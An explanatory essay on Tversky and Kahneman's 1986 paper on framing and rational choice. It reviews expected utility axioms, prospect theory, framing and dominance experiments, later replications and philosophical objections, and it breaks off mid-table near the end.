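# Tversky and Kahneman's "Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" (1986)

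## What does the paper argue?

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argue that no single theory can properly be both normative (a theory of how people should choose) and descriptive (a theory of how they do choose). They base this conclusion on two claims about how people choose: the wording of a choice often changes what people prefer, and people sometimes pick an option that is plainly worse than another on offer.

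The paper appeared in October 1986 in a *Journal of Business* supplement on the behavioural foundations of economics, which grew out of a conference at the University of Chicago in October 1985. The conference organisers, Hogarth and Reder (1986), wrote in their *Prefatory Note* that it was prompted by a growing number of experiments, at first almost all by psychologists, that showed systematic departures from rational economic behaviour. The University of Chicago Press reissued the papers as a book, Hogarth and Reder's *Rational Choice: The Contrast between Economics and Psychology* (1987).

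Tversky and Kahneman describe the article as a review of their earlier work from a new perspective, and only five of its twelve numbered choice problems (3, 4, 7, 8 and 12) were new. The new part is mostly the argument about what the experiments mean for the theory of rational choice.

### Expected utility theory and its four rules

The paper criticizes expected utility theory, which deals with choices between prospects, or options described by their possible outcomes and the probability of each. According to the theory, a person gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The person then adds up the results for each prospect and chooses the one with the highest total.

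In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) give the example of a choice between a 50% chance of winning 1,000 Israeli pounds and 450 pounds for sure. Take someone who starts with nothing and whose utility for money is its square root. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8 and the sure amount has a utility of 21.2, so this person takes the 450, although the gamble pays 500 on average. A utility curve that flattens as wealth grows produces this caution, which economists call risk aversion. In the standard version, utility depends on how much wealth the person ends up with, not on whether they gained or lost money to get there.

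In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this way of choosing from a few simple principles. Tversky and Kahneman identify four substantive rules behind it, apart from some technical assumptions.

Cancellation is the rule that states of the world in which all options give the same outcome should not affect the choice. Someone who prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Paris should also prefer a ticket for the Rome trip if it rains tomorrow to a ticket for the Paris trip if it rains. Both tickets are worthless if it stays dry, so that possibility should not affect the choice. The usual defence is that only one state will occur, so it is reasonable to compare the options state by state.

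Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. A trader could charge that person a few pence for each swap until they had their original drink back, a trick theorists call a money pump.

Dominance is the rule that an option should be chosen over another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If two bets on the same coin both pay $10 for heads, but one pays $6 for tails and the other pays $5, the bet that pays $6 dominates. Stochastic dominance extends the rule to probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a 30% chance of $10 stochastically dominates a 25% chance of $10.

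Invariance is the rule that two descriptions of the same choice should yield the same preference. A bet with a 25% chance of winning is also a bet with a 75% chance of not winning, so anyone who accepts it under one description should accept it under the other. Two descriptions count as the same choice if the chooser would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem, and the rule applies even when the chooser has not reflected. Theorists seldom list invariance as an axiom, because a model that represents options as random variables already leaves out how they are worded.

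Tversky and Kahneman rank the four rules from least to most compelling: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. Many theorists had rejected cancellation. Transitivity is open to question, since a person who cares about regret may reasonably value an option differently depending on what they gave up for it. Dominance is simpler than either and harder to deny, and nobody disputed invariance. The ranking rests more on intuition and agreement among theorists than on proof. Tversky and Kahneman can cite an argument for cancellation and for transitivity, but for invariance they mostly point out that describing the same outcomes differently should not change the choice, and it is hard to see what more basic principle could support this.

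### From the rules to the conclusion

Set out in steps, with the third one left implicit in the paper, the argument runs:

1. Any adequate theory of how one should choose must include invariance and dominance.
2. People break both rules, often and in predictable directions.
3. An accurate theory of how people choose must allow for those breaches.
4. Therefore no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate.

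The argument is logically valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. The best-known evidence for step 2 is a problem about a deadly disease, in which most people choose the safer programme when the options are described in terms of lives saved and the riskier one when they are described in terms of deaths. This shift goes the same way in group after group, so a theorist can't treat it as noise around a rational average, as they could with random errors.

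The experiments also give Step 1 some support. Tversky and Kahneman report that people nearly always follow the rules in a transparent problem, one worded so that the relevant rule is easy to see and apply, and often break them otherwise. This suggests that people accept the rules but fail to notice when they apply. Kahneman and Tversky had already written in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice the inconsistency, but that in many situations they never get the chance to discover it.

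Other theorists had responded to awkward evidence by weakening the normative theory. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais constructed choices in which people give extra weight to a sure thing, which violates cancellation. Several theorists then dropped cancellation as a requirement of rational choice, and others dropped transitivity to make room for regret. These changes made the behaviour count as rational, so one theory could still both describe and prescribe choice. Tversky and Kahneman call the failures they document "too fundamental to be accommodated by relaxing the normative system". A sensible person might reject cancellation, but a standard that let the same person prefer A to B under one wording and B to A under another could not guide the choice between them.

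### The descriptive theory

Tversky and Kahneman propose replacing expected utility theory with prospect theory, which they introduced in 1979, but only to describe behaviour. Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases.

In the framing phase, people form a picture, or frame, of the available acts, the possible outcomes and the chances that connect them. The frame depends on the wording of the problem and on their norms, habits and expectations. People code outcomes as gains or losses relative to a neutral reference point, which is often but not always their present position. They may also drop components that the options share, round off awkward numbers, and reject an option when they can see that another dominates it.

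In the evaluation phase they put a value on each framed prospect and choose the highest. For a prospect that yields x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are, the value is

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

Here v is the subjective value of a gain or loss, and π(p) is the decision weight, or how much a stated probability p counts in the choice. When the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one and both outcomes are gains or both are losses, the chooser treats the smaller outcome, y, as certain and applies the decision weight only to the difference in value between x and y. The formula is then v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)].

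The value function v has an S shape. It flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions, so the step from $100 to $200 feels larger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, and the same goes for losses. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses, at least when the probabilities are not small. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion, which would explain why people turn down a fair bet on a coin toss. Tversky and Kahneman exempt ruinous losses and amounts with special significance from this typical shape.

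The weighting function π is 0 for impossible events and 1 for events that are certain. It overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. The weights of p and 1 − p generally add up to less than 1. Halving a chance from 80% to 40% removes a larger share of its weight than halving it from 20% to 10%.

The 1986 paper gives only the shapes. For numbers one has to go to Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, where they revised the theory. They had 25 graduate students choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles and series of sure amounts, and then fitted curves to each student's choices. With the median estimates, the value function is

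v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

and the weighting functions, now separate for gains and losses, are

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

w⁻(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

For a prospect with at most one gain and one loss, w⁺ replaces π for the gain and w⁻ replaces it for the loss. The formulas give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
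|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

Someone offered a coin toss to win or lose $100 values the gain at 57.5 and the loss at −129.5. The bet has a value of 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −35, so they decline it.

These figures are suitable only for rough estimates. Under the formulas, a person who could lose $100 on the toss would need a possible gain of about $274 to accept it, but the students' median answer was $202. The multiplier of 2.25 also looks a little high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

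The theory has a bigger gap in its framing phase, which has no equations. Tversky and Kahneman identify some common rules of framing but admit that they have no formal theory of it. The theory makes a definite prediction once the frame is given, but the researcher often has to judge from the wording which frame a person will adopt.

### What would make choices invariant

One of two things that could guarantee that wording made no difference is a standard or "canonical" representation, a single form into which people convert every version of a problem before they evaluate it. Vision works this way, so a white circle seen from an angle in dim light still looks white and round, not grey and elliptical. Listeners similarly remember the content of a sentence and forget its grammar. Tversky and Kahneman find no such automatic conversion in choice. People tend to evaluate a problem in the form in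 which they receive it. Expected utility theory in effect assumes that the conversion has taken place, because it evaluates outcomes in terms of final wealth.

The other safeguard is to value every option at its expected value, the average payout in money. Amounts of money add up to the same total however a description splits them, so the split would not matter. With the curved value function, it does. For example, a net gain of $100 can be described as $100 or as a $300 prize with a $200 fee. By the 1992 formula, a plain gain of $100 is worth 57.5, but someone who values the prize and the fee separately gets 151.3 − 238.3 = −87 and would want to avoid the deal. People could prevent this by caring only about averages, but then they would have no reason to buy insurance at a price above its average payout.

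### Incentives, learning and markets

Economists defended using rational models to predict behaviour even though people violate them. They argued that serious violations occur only when little is at stake, that experience soon removes them, or that market forces cancel their effects. Tversky and Kahneman call these claims "bolstering assumptions". Even if true, they would not make it rational to let wording determine a choice, but they would leave fewer cases, perhaps almost none, that need a separate descriptive theory.

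On incentives, Tversky and Kahneman reply that money works by making people pay attention and think for longer. This reduces careless mistakes but does little to correct faulty intuitions, just as a cash prize would not make an optical illusion go away. Later evidence mostly favours this view. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session, yet still priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average payout. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi bonuses worth more than a month's income. The students took about 40% longer over the tasks, but only one of six tasks showed a statistically significant improvement, and error rates stayed between 40% and 90%. None of the tasks tested framing, so the study supports the general point about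 incentives but leaves open whether incentives reduce framing effects.

Tversky and Kahneman answer that learning needs quick and accurate feedback. Managers and politicians often see results late, cannot trace them to one decision, never find out what the alternative would have brought, and face many of their biggest decisions only once. The best evidence on the other side comes from List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*. In tests with nearly 500 participants in a working marketplace, inexperienced consumers behaved much as prospect theory predicts, and those with intense market experience largely as standard theory predicts. So experience can remove at least some of these effects. But people who trade constantly are close to the ideal case for learning, and Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, points out that high stakes and frequent practice seldom go together.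 Households, for example, buy milk every week but choose a career or a retirement plan a few times at most.

Competition in markets can punish an error only where someone profits by correcting it. The 1986 paper gives the example of racetracks, where bets on the winner are priced efficiently, but gamblers underrate the favourite's chance of coming second or third by enough that others can profit by betting against them. Thaler adds that firms often do better by catering to a mistake. He cites gym members who paid $70 a month and went so rarely that each visit cost them over $17. Gyms gain nothing by telling these members that a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

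Smith (1991), in *Rational Choice*, a review article on the conference volume, still defended standard theory, maintaining that most of it is a correct first approximation to motivated behaviour in laboratory markets, though incomplete. Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, published in the same journal issue as Tversky and Kahneman's paper, turned the analogy with optical illusions against the psychologists: illusions may teach us how the brain works, but they hardly ever stop us seeing what is in front of us. He wanted to know how often irrational choices occur in real markets and how much they cost, and thought that behavioural researchers had only begun to find out. These were fair questions, and a set of questionnaire problems, however striking, could not answer them.

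## How can a change of wording reverse a choice?

Tversky and Kahneman test invariance by describing the same choice to two groups of people in different words. If people followed this rule, the two groups would answer alike, apart from chance differences between them.

The first problem comes from a 1982 study in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the recovery period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Among 247 people who read these survival figures, 18% preferred radiation. Among 336 who read the same figures stated as deaths, 44% did. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% impresses people more than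 raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

In the better-known disease problem, respondents imagined that the United States expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. A group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although A and C have the same result. Describing the outcomes as lives saved leads people to count from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while describing them as deaths leads people to count from zero deaths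 and see each victim as a loss.

The choice of reference point also affects what people think is fair. In telephone interviews, 62% called it unfair for a company to cut wages by 7% during a recession without inflation. Only 22% called it unfair for the company to raise wages by 5% while prices rose by 12%, although this leaves workers almost as badly off.

### The reversal in numbers

In Problem 3, 126 people imagined being $300 richer and then chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Most of them (72%) chose the sure gain. In Problem 4, 128 people imagined being $500 richer and then chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Only 36% chose the sure loss. Yet in both problems the sure option leaves a person $400 richer than today, and the gamble leaves them either $300 or $500 richer.

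Expected utility theory depends only on these final amounts, so it predicts the same choice both times. A person with square-root utility and no other money gets a utility of 20 from the sure $400 and an expected utility of 19.8 from the gamble, so they should choose the sure $400 in both problems. Theories based on regret can't explain the switch either, because the outcomes a person might regret are the same in both problems.

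According to prospect theory, people set the initial bonus aside and evaluate only the gains and losses that follow. As an illustration, the 1992 estimates give these values:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 (gains) | 57.5 | 0.421 × 105.9, or about 44.5 |
| Problem 4 (losses) | −129.5 | 0.454 × −238.3, or about −108.2 |

The sure option has the higher value in Problem 3, and the gamble has the higher value in Problem 4. The estimates come from other people's choices, so they show how the theory can produce the reversal but don't measure what these respondents were thinking.

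The bend in the value curve causes this reversal. Even if people gave a 50% chance its full weight, the gamble would be worth about 53 in Problem 3 and −119 in Problem 4, and the preference would still switch. The low weights only widen the gap between the options in both problems. Loss aversion plays no part, because it multiplies the values of both options in Problem 4 by 2.25, which leaves their order unchanged.

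The explanation depends on people ignoring the bonus, and Tversky and Kahneman checked this with additional questions. Changing a person's initial wealth by $200 had little or no effect on choices, while moving the reference point by the same amount had a large effect.

All these choices were hypothetical. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a 2002 experiment in which Kühberger and his colleagues compared real with hypothetical payoffs. The usual pattern appeared with larger sums, but with small sums people took the risk.

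### Does the effect replicate?

The framing effect in the disease problem has been replicated, at about half its original size. In the 2014 Many Labs project, which repeated 13 well-known psychological experiments, research teams gave the problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as a success with an effect size of d = 0.60 (Cohen's d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). The 1986 percentages convert to a d of about 1.2. Kühberger translates 0.60 into a gap like the one between 36% and 64%, or 28 percentage points, compared with 50 points in the original.

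The largest test took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of 0.69. They had predicted a larger effect than in Many Labs because they expected anxious people to be more sensitive to wording, and the effect was slightly larger among respondents under more stress. It also varied considerably between countries. The sample doesn't represent any country's population, because the researchers recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters of the respondents were women. Still, finding the effect among so many people in so many countries makes it very hard to dismiss as an accident of one North American student sample.

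Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports a failed replication. The 1,000 Americans surveyed in autumn 2020 imagined running their state's pandemic policy, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The share who chose the certain option differed by only about 5 points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant. Gaines suggests that people may resist framing when a choice is important enough, but is cautious because respondents who had lost a friend, relative or co-worker to the virus showed a larger gap of about 20 points. There were only 134 of these respondents, too few to settle the matter.

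Gaines also compared this result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the one in Many Labs. The results were similar whether the problem mentioned COVID or an unnamed disease. FORRT lists a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues that also found the effect for both real and hypothetical diseases. The failed replication therefore looks like an outlier, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

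Pooled results suggest a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points. Kühberger cites a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with problems like this one, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. He also cites a 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues, which found an average gap of about 26 points across problems that varied in subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), size of the stakes, probabilities and layout.

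A gap of 22 points still turns a majority for the sure option into a majority for the gamble. But it shows only that wording decides the answer for at least 22% of people. The true share may be higher, because some people may switch in the opposite direction and hide part of the effect. These figures are also compatible with most people giving the same answer under either wording, which limits how far they support the claim that people "often" violate invariance.

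### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

If "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" mean different things to an ordinary reader, a person can respond to them differently without breaking a rule of rational choice.

The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the certain programme really is better in the first version than in the second. Mandel added the word "exactly" to rule out this reading. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

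This seemed to strongly support the objection, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in class for years, and in two recent years 63% of 250 students chose to save 200 for certain while 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel disputed the replication in a published reply, and in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022) he still maintains that researchers can infer nothing about rationality from two frames that are not equivalent. That is true, but the "at least" reading can't account for most of the effect if the effect persists when "exactly" is added.

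A stronger objection is that the problem describes the certain programme incompletely. It says that 200 people will be saved and does not mention the other 400, but it gives both possible results of the risky programme. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when the description of the certain programme is completed, as in "200 people saved and 400 people not saved". This is less damaging to prospect theory than it seems, because a programme described by both survivors and deaths no longer suggests one reference point, so the theory makes no clear prediction that the result could contradict.

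Removing words from the risky option gives a sharper test. Prospect theory assigns a value of zero to an outcome in which nobody is saved, so deleting the phrase about it should change nothing. Under fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, the deletion should eliminate the framing effect. The theory holds that people choose by the gist of a problem and use exact numbers only if the gist doesn't distinguish the options. In the "saved" version, they compare "some people will be saved" with "some will be saved or no one will be saved" and choose the certain option. In the "die" version, they compare "some will die" with "some will die or no one will die" and choose the gamble. Without the zero outcome, the two options in each version have the same gist.

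Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, ran this test on 1,119 people in China, in a preregistered replication of a 2010 experiment by Kühberger and Tanner. The participants answered four problems about matters such as polluted water and diseased fish. The shares who chose the gamble were:

| What the risky option states | Gain wording | Loss wording |
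|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 44% | 65% |
| Only the outcome that is not zero | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero outcome | 31% | 76% |

The effect vanished in the second version, and Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further studies with other probabilities and payoffs. This is evidence against the value curve as an explanation of the disease problem. The 1992 version of the theory also predicts that people will gamble for unlikely gains and play safe against unlikely losses, but the 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal in framing problems.

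Fuzzy-trace theory is a much weaker defense of the respondents' choices, because someone who chooses by gist still gives different answers to the same facts. The experiment also can't show that prospect theory is wrong about money, because the sure option in Problems 3 and 4 states its whole outcome, and few readers would take "a sure loss of $100" to mean at least $100.

Craig McKenzie and Shlomi Sher make a different argument, that two logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. People tend to call a glass half full if it was empty before, so the phrase is a clue to what the glass held earlier. Similarly, a listener may take "200 people will be saved" as a hint that this is more than anyone expected. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues call this information leakage and argue that a rational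 listener should sometimes respond to it.

In ordinary conversation, a speaker's wording can surely leak an opinion. A doctor who talks about survival may well be recommending the treatment. It is harder to see what the wording could hint at in the lung cancer problem, where each group read about both treatments in the same terms, with full figures for three points in time. Any hint in the word "live" would favour surgery and radiation alike. A hint is more plausible in the disease problem, since only the certain option is described incompletely, but the text does state how many deaths to expect. Without an experiment that separates the hint from the wording, it is hard to say how much of the effect leakage explains.

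Work with animals suggests that reference points matter even without language. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained one group of starlings to expect one food pellet and another to expect seven. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Much like people, they were more cautious when four pellets was a gain over what they expected. But the two groups had different experiences in training, so the experiment is evidence for reference points and not for a failure of invariance.

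### Must a rational person obey invariance?

Everything so far assumes that the rule is correct. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects it for some choices. His leading example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his men, but he prefers failing his men to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, but the first description brings out a real reason to do it and the second a real reason not to. Bermúdez concludes that a person who takes a complicated situation seriously may rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions.

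Several commentators replied that Agamemnon's preferences are about parts of the outcome. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between their aspects. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) treats Agamemnon's preferences as holding when other things are equal, so he would rather obey than fail his men if nothing else were at stake, but other things are at stake. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, adds that Agamemnon knows both descriptions fit the same outcome, so he can't restrict his preferences to the outcome under one description.

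I don't see how Bermúdez could answer this reply, since Agamemnon's choice commits him to the whole act, with both aspects. Bermúdez's example also has little bearing on the disease problem. Agamemnon knows both descriptions and feels torn, while each respondent saw only one wording, and "400 die" adds no moral consideration that "200 of 600 are saved" leaves out.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, sympathise with Bermúdez's conclusion but give it a better foundation. Invariance assumes that a rational person can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Economists call this completeness, and it is a strong assumption. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. That person makes no mistake by either buying the hat or leaving it at $14, and the same is true at $15. If a person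 neither ranks two medical programmes nor is exactly indifferent between them, they can choose different programmes under different wordings without ever choosing the worse one.

Many people have probably never worked out how many certain survivors they would give up for a chance of saving everyone. Zhou and colleagues asked people to choose between saving 10 children for certain and a gamble that would save 8, 10 or 12 on average. Consistent with this explanation, the gamble's average made no significant difference to people's choices, though the wording still affected them.

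Incomplete preferences would explain why neither answer is wrong, but they do not make the wording a good way to decide. Someone who rejects programme C because 400 people will die has an equally strong reason to reject programme A, which most people accept. And if the wording decides whenever people have no firm preference, whoever writes the description can make the choice for them.

Respondents' own views of these reversals are less clear than the 1986 paper suggests. On several occasions, Tversky and Kahneman showed the same people both versions of the disease problem and discussed their conflicting answers with them. Many still wanted to avoid risk in the version about lives saved and take it in the version about lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. The paper compares this persistent effect to a visual illusion but does not report how many people experienced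 it. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants in recent studies often saw nothing unreasonable in answering the two versions differently, and that arguments for and against invariance hardly changed their views.

These findings weaken the claim that people accept the rule and merely fail to notice when it applies. They don't refute the rule, which is about what people should do, but its defenders must rely more on argument and less on the claim that everyone would agree to it on reflection. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge a limit to the argument from incomplete preferences, which excuses a choice that depends on wording only if the person never takes an option that is definitely worse than another on offer.

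## Why do people choose an option that is plainly worse?

Tversky and Kahneman describe two experiments in which most people chose a dominated option. Incomplete preferences can't justify such a choice. In both experiments, the better option was easy to identify when the choice was presented differently.

### Two decisions judged one at a time

In Problem 2, 150 people had to read two decisions before answering either. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain (84%) and most gambled on the loss (87%). Together, the two answers give these results:

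| Pair of choices | Share who chose it | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | 73% | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | 3% | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair pays $10 more at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined results, everyone chose the better pair.

People evidently judged each decision separately, choosing the sure gain in one and gambling to avoid the sure loss in the other. But the two gambles carry the same risk, because adding $1,000 to both outcomes of the second produces the first. Someone who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 on average to avoid that risk, then accepts it in the other decision without improving their average result. If they swapped both choices, they would face the same risk and have $10 more.

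Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that this mistake doesn't depend on prospect theory. They define a person's risk premium as the average payout of a gamble minus the sure amount that the person finds equally attractive. If the premium changes when the same sum is added to every outcome, a person who judges decisions one at a time will choose a dominated combination of options in some pair of simple decisions. Only people whose premium never changes in this way avoid the mistake, and economists widely agree that a constant premium is not the best description of how people treat risk.

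They also repeated the experiment in a London laboratory and in a survey of the American public. The shares who chose the worse pair were:

| Version | Two separate decisions | Combined results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small sums, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small sums, hypothetical | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory, large sums, hypothetical | 54% | not tested |
| US survey, large sums, hypothetical | 66% | 6% |

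Real payment made no significant difference, but the size of the sums did. With real money, the rate of choosing the worse combination was also well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found in their own paid version. The decision about gains seems to be the less reliable part of the effect. Under the 1992 estimates, the sure $240 and the gamble have almost equal values (124 and 127), while gambling on the loss is clearly favoured (−615 for the gamble against −763 for the sure loss). In the paid laboratory version, about half of the participants took the sure gain and about two-thirds gambled on the loss.

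Even so, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions without considering the others. They had no good explanation for the choices people made in one of their new problems. Its options included an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, and an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Although people were shown these combined results, 29% still chose the option without the $100.

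### The same lotteries with fewer colours

Eighty-eight people chose between two boxes of marbles in Problem 7. The colour of a marble drawn at random determined what they won or lost.

| Marbles in each box | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% white | $0 | $0 |
| 6% red | Win $45 | Win $45 |
| 1% green | Win $30 | Win $45 |
| 1% blue | Lose $15 | Lose $10 |
| 2% yellow | Lose $15 | Lose $15 |

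The better lottery pays at least as much for every colour, and all 88 people chose it. Problem 8 gave 124 people the same two lotteries after merging the colours that paid the same amount:

| Colour | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90%, $0 | 90%, $0 |
| Red | 6%, win $45 | 7%, win $45 |
| Green | 1%, win $30 | 1%, lose $10 |
| Yellow | 3%, lose $15 | 2%, lose $15 |

Now 58% chose the worse lottery, even though one participant in ten would actually play the lottery they chose. Comparing the boxes colour by colour no longer works, because a green marble wins $30 in one and loses $10 in the other. The worse lottery also appears to offer two ways to win and one way to lose, while the better one appears to offer one way to win and two ways to lose.

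Perhaps the major finding, in Tversky and Kahneman's view, is that people follow the rules in transparent problems but often break them in others. They compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. A rectangle drawn around the lines lets the viewer infer which is longer, but that inference is separate from the visual impression.

### Certainty and pseudocertainty

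Cancellation follows the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of people three choices between a likelier $30 and a less likely $45:

| Problem | Chance of $30 | Chance of $45 | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Certain | 80% | 78% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 42% |
| 11 | Certain, if the game reaches its second stage | 80%, if the game reaches its second stage | 74% |

Expected utility theory doesn't allow the switch between Problems 9 and 10. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a person who prefers the sure $30 must have u(30) > 0.8 × u(45). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45), so this person should also choose the $30 option in Problem 10.

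Prospect theory explains the switch by the extra weight people give to certainty, which Tversky and Kahneman call the certainty effect. With the 1992 weights, lowering an outcome's probability from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces its weight by only 10%. The larger prize makes up for the 10% reduction but not the 39% one.

In Problem 11, the game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize, and people must choose before they know whether it will. Only a quarter of games reach the second stage, so the overall chances of winning are 25% and 20%, as in Problem 10. Yet most people chose as in Problem 9. They ignored the first stage, which is the same for both options, and treated the $30 as certain, a pattern called the pseudocertainty effect. In a similar problem, 32% of 72 physicians preferred the cancer treatment with the shorter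 life expectancy when they saw its overall chance of success, but 68% preferred it when the chance that the tumour was treatable was stated separately.

So people follow cancellation when a problem's stages make it easy to apply, but not when the probabilities of the stages have already been multiplied together. Theories that drop cancellation to make the switch between Problems 9 and 10 rational can't explain this, because they still predict the same answer in Problems 10 and 11. Regret could also explain the choices, since a person who gambles and loses in the second stage of Problem 11 knows that the other choice would have paid $30. But when Tversky and Kahneman made regret equally possible in all three problems, both effects were as strong as before.

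The certainty effect is among the best-replicated results in this literature. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The certainty effect replicated in every country, as did the finding that dividing a choice into stages changes preferences. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The study did not test dominance, because none of the 1979 problems included a dominated option.

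### How prospect theory gained and lost Problem 8

The 1979 theory gives each outcome a weight that depends only on that outcome's own probability. Small probabilities get extra weight, so a chance counts for more when a description splits it into smaller chances. As a result, the formula can value a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Kahneman and Tversky relied on the framing phase, which they then called editing, to remove visibly dominated options.

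The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1982 that prospect theory was "unacceptable as a descriptive model of behavior toward risk" because it implied violations of stochastic dominance. Tversky and Kahneman replied in 1986 that people do commit the violations the theory predicts, and cited Problems 2 and 8. This is the right kind of answer for a descriptive theory, but only Problem 8 supports the weighting formula, because the mistake in Problem 2 comes from judging two decisions separately.

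Six years later, Tversky and Kahneman replaced the formula. They explained that many theorists were reluctant to give up stochastic dominance and the old weights were hard to extend to prospects with many outcomes. The new version, cumulative prospect theory, adopts an idea John Quiggin proposed in 1982. The theory weights the chance of doing at least as well as each gain, or at least as badly as each loss. An outcome's weight is the amount that including it adds to this weighted chance.

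In Problem 8, for example, the worse lottery has a 6% chance of winning at least $45 and a 7% chance of winning at least $30. The weights for these chances are 0.144 and 0.156, so the $30 prize gets a weight of only 0.012. The older method would give the prize's 1% chance a weight of 0.055.

As an illustration, the 1992 estimates give the lotteries these values:

| Method | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
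|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, Problem 7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Separate weights, Problem 8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
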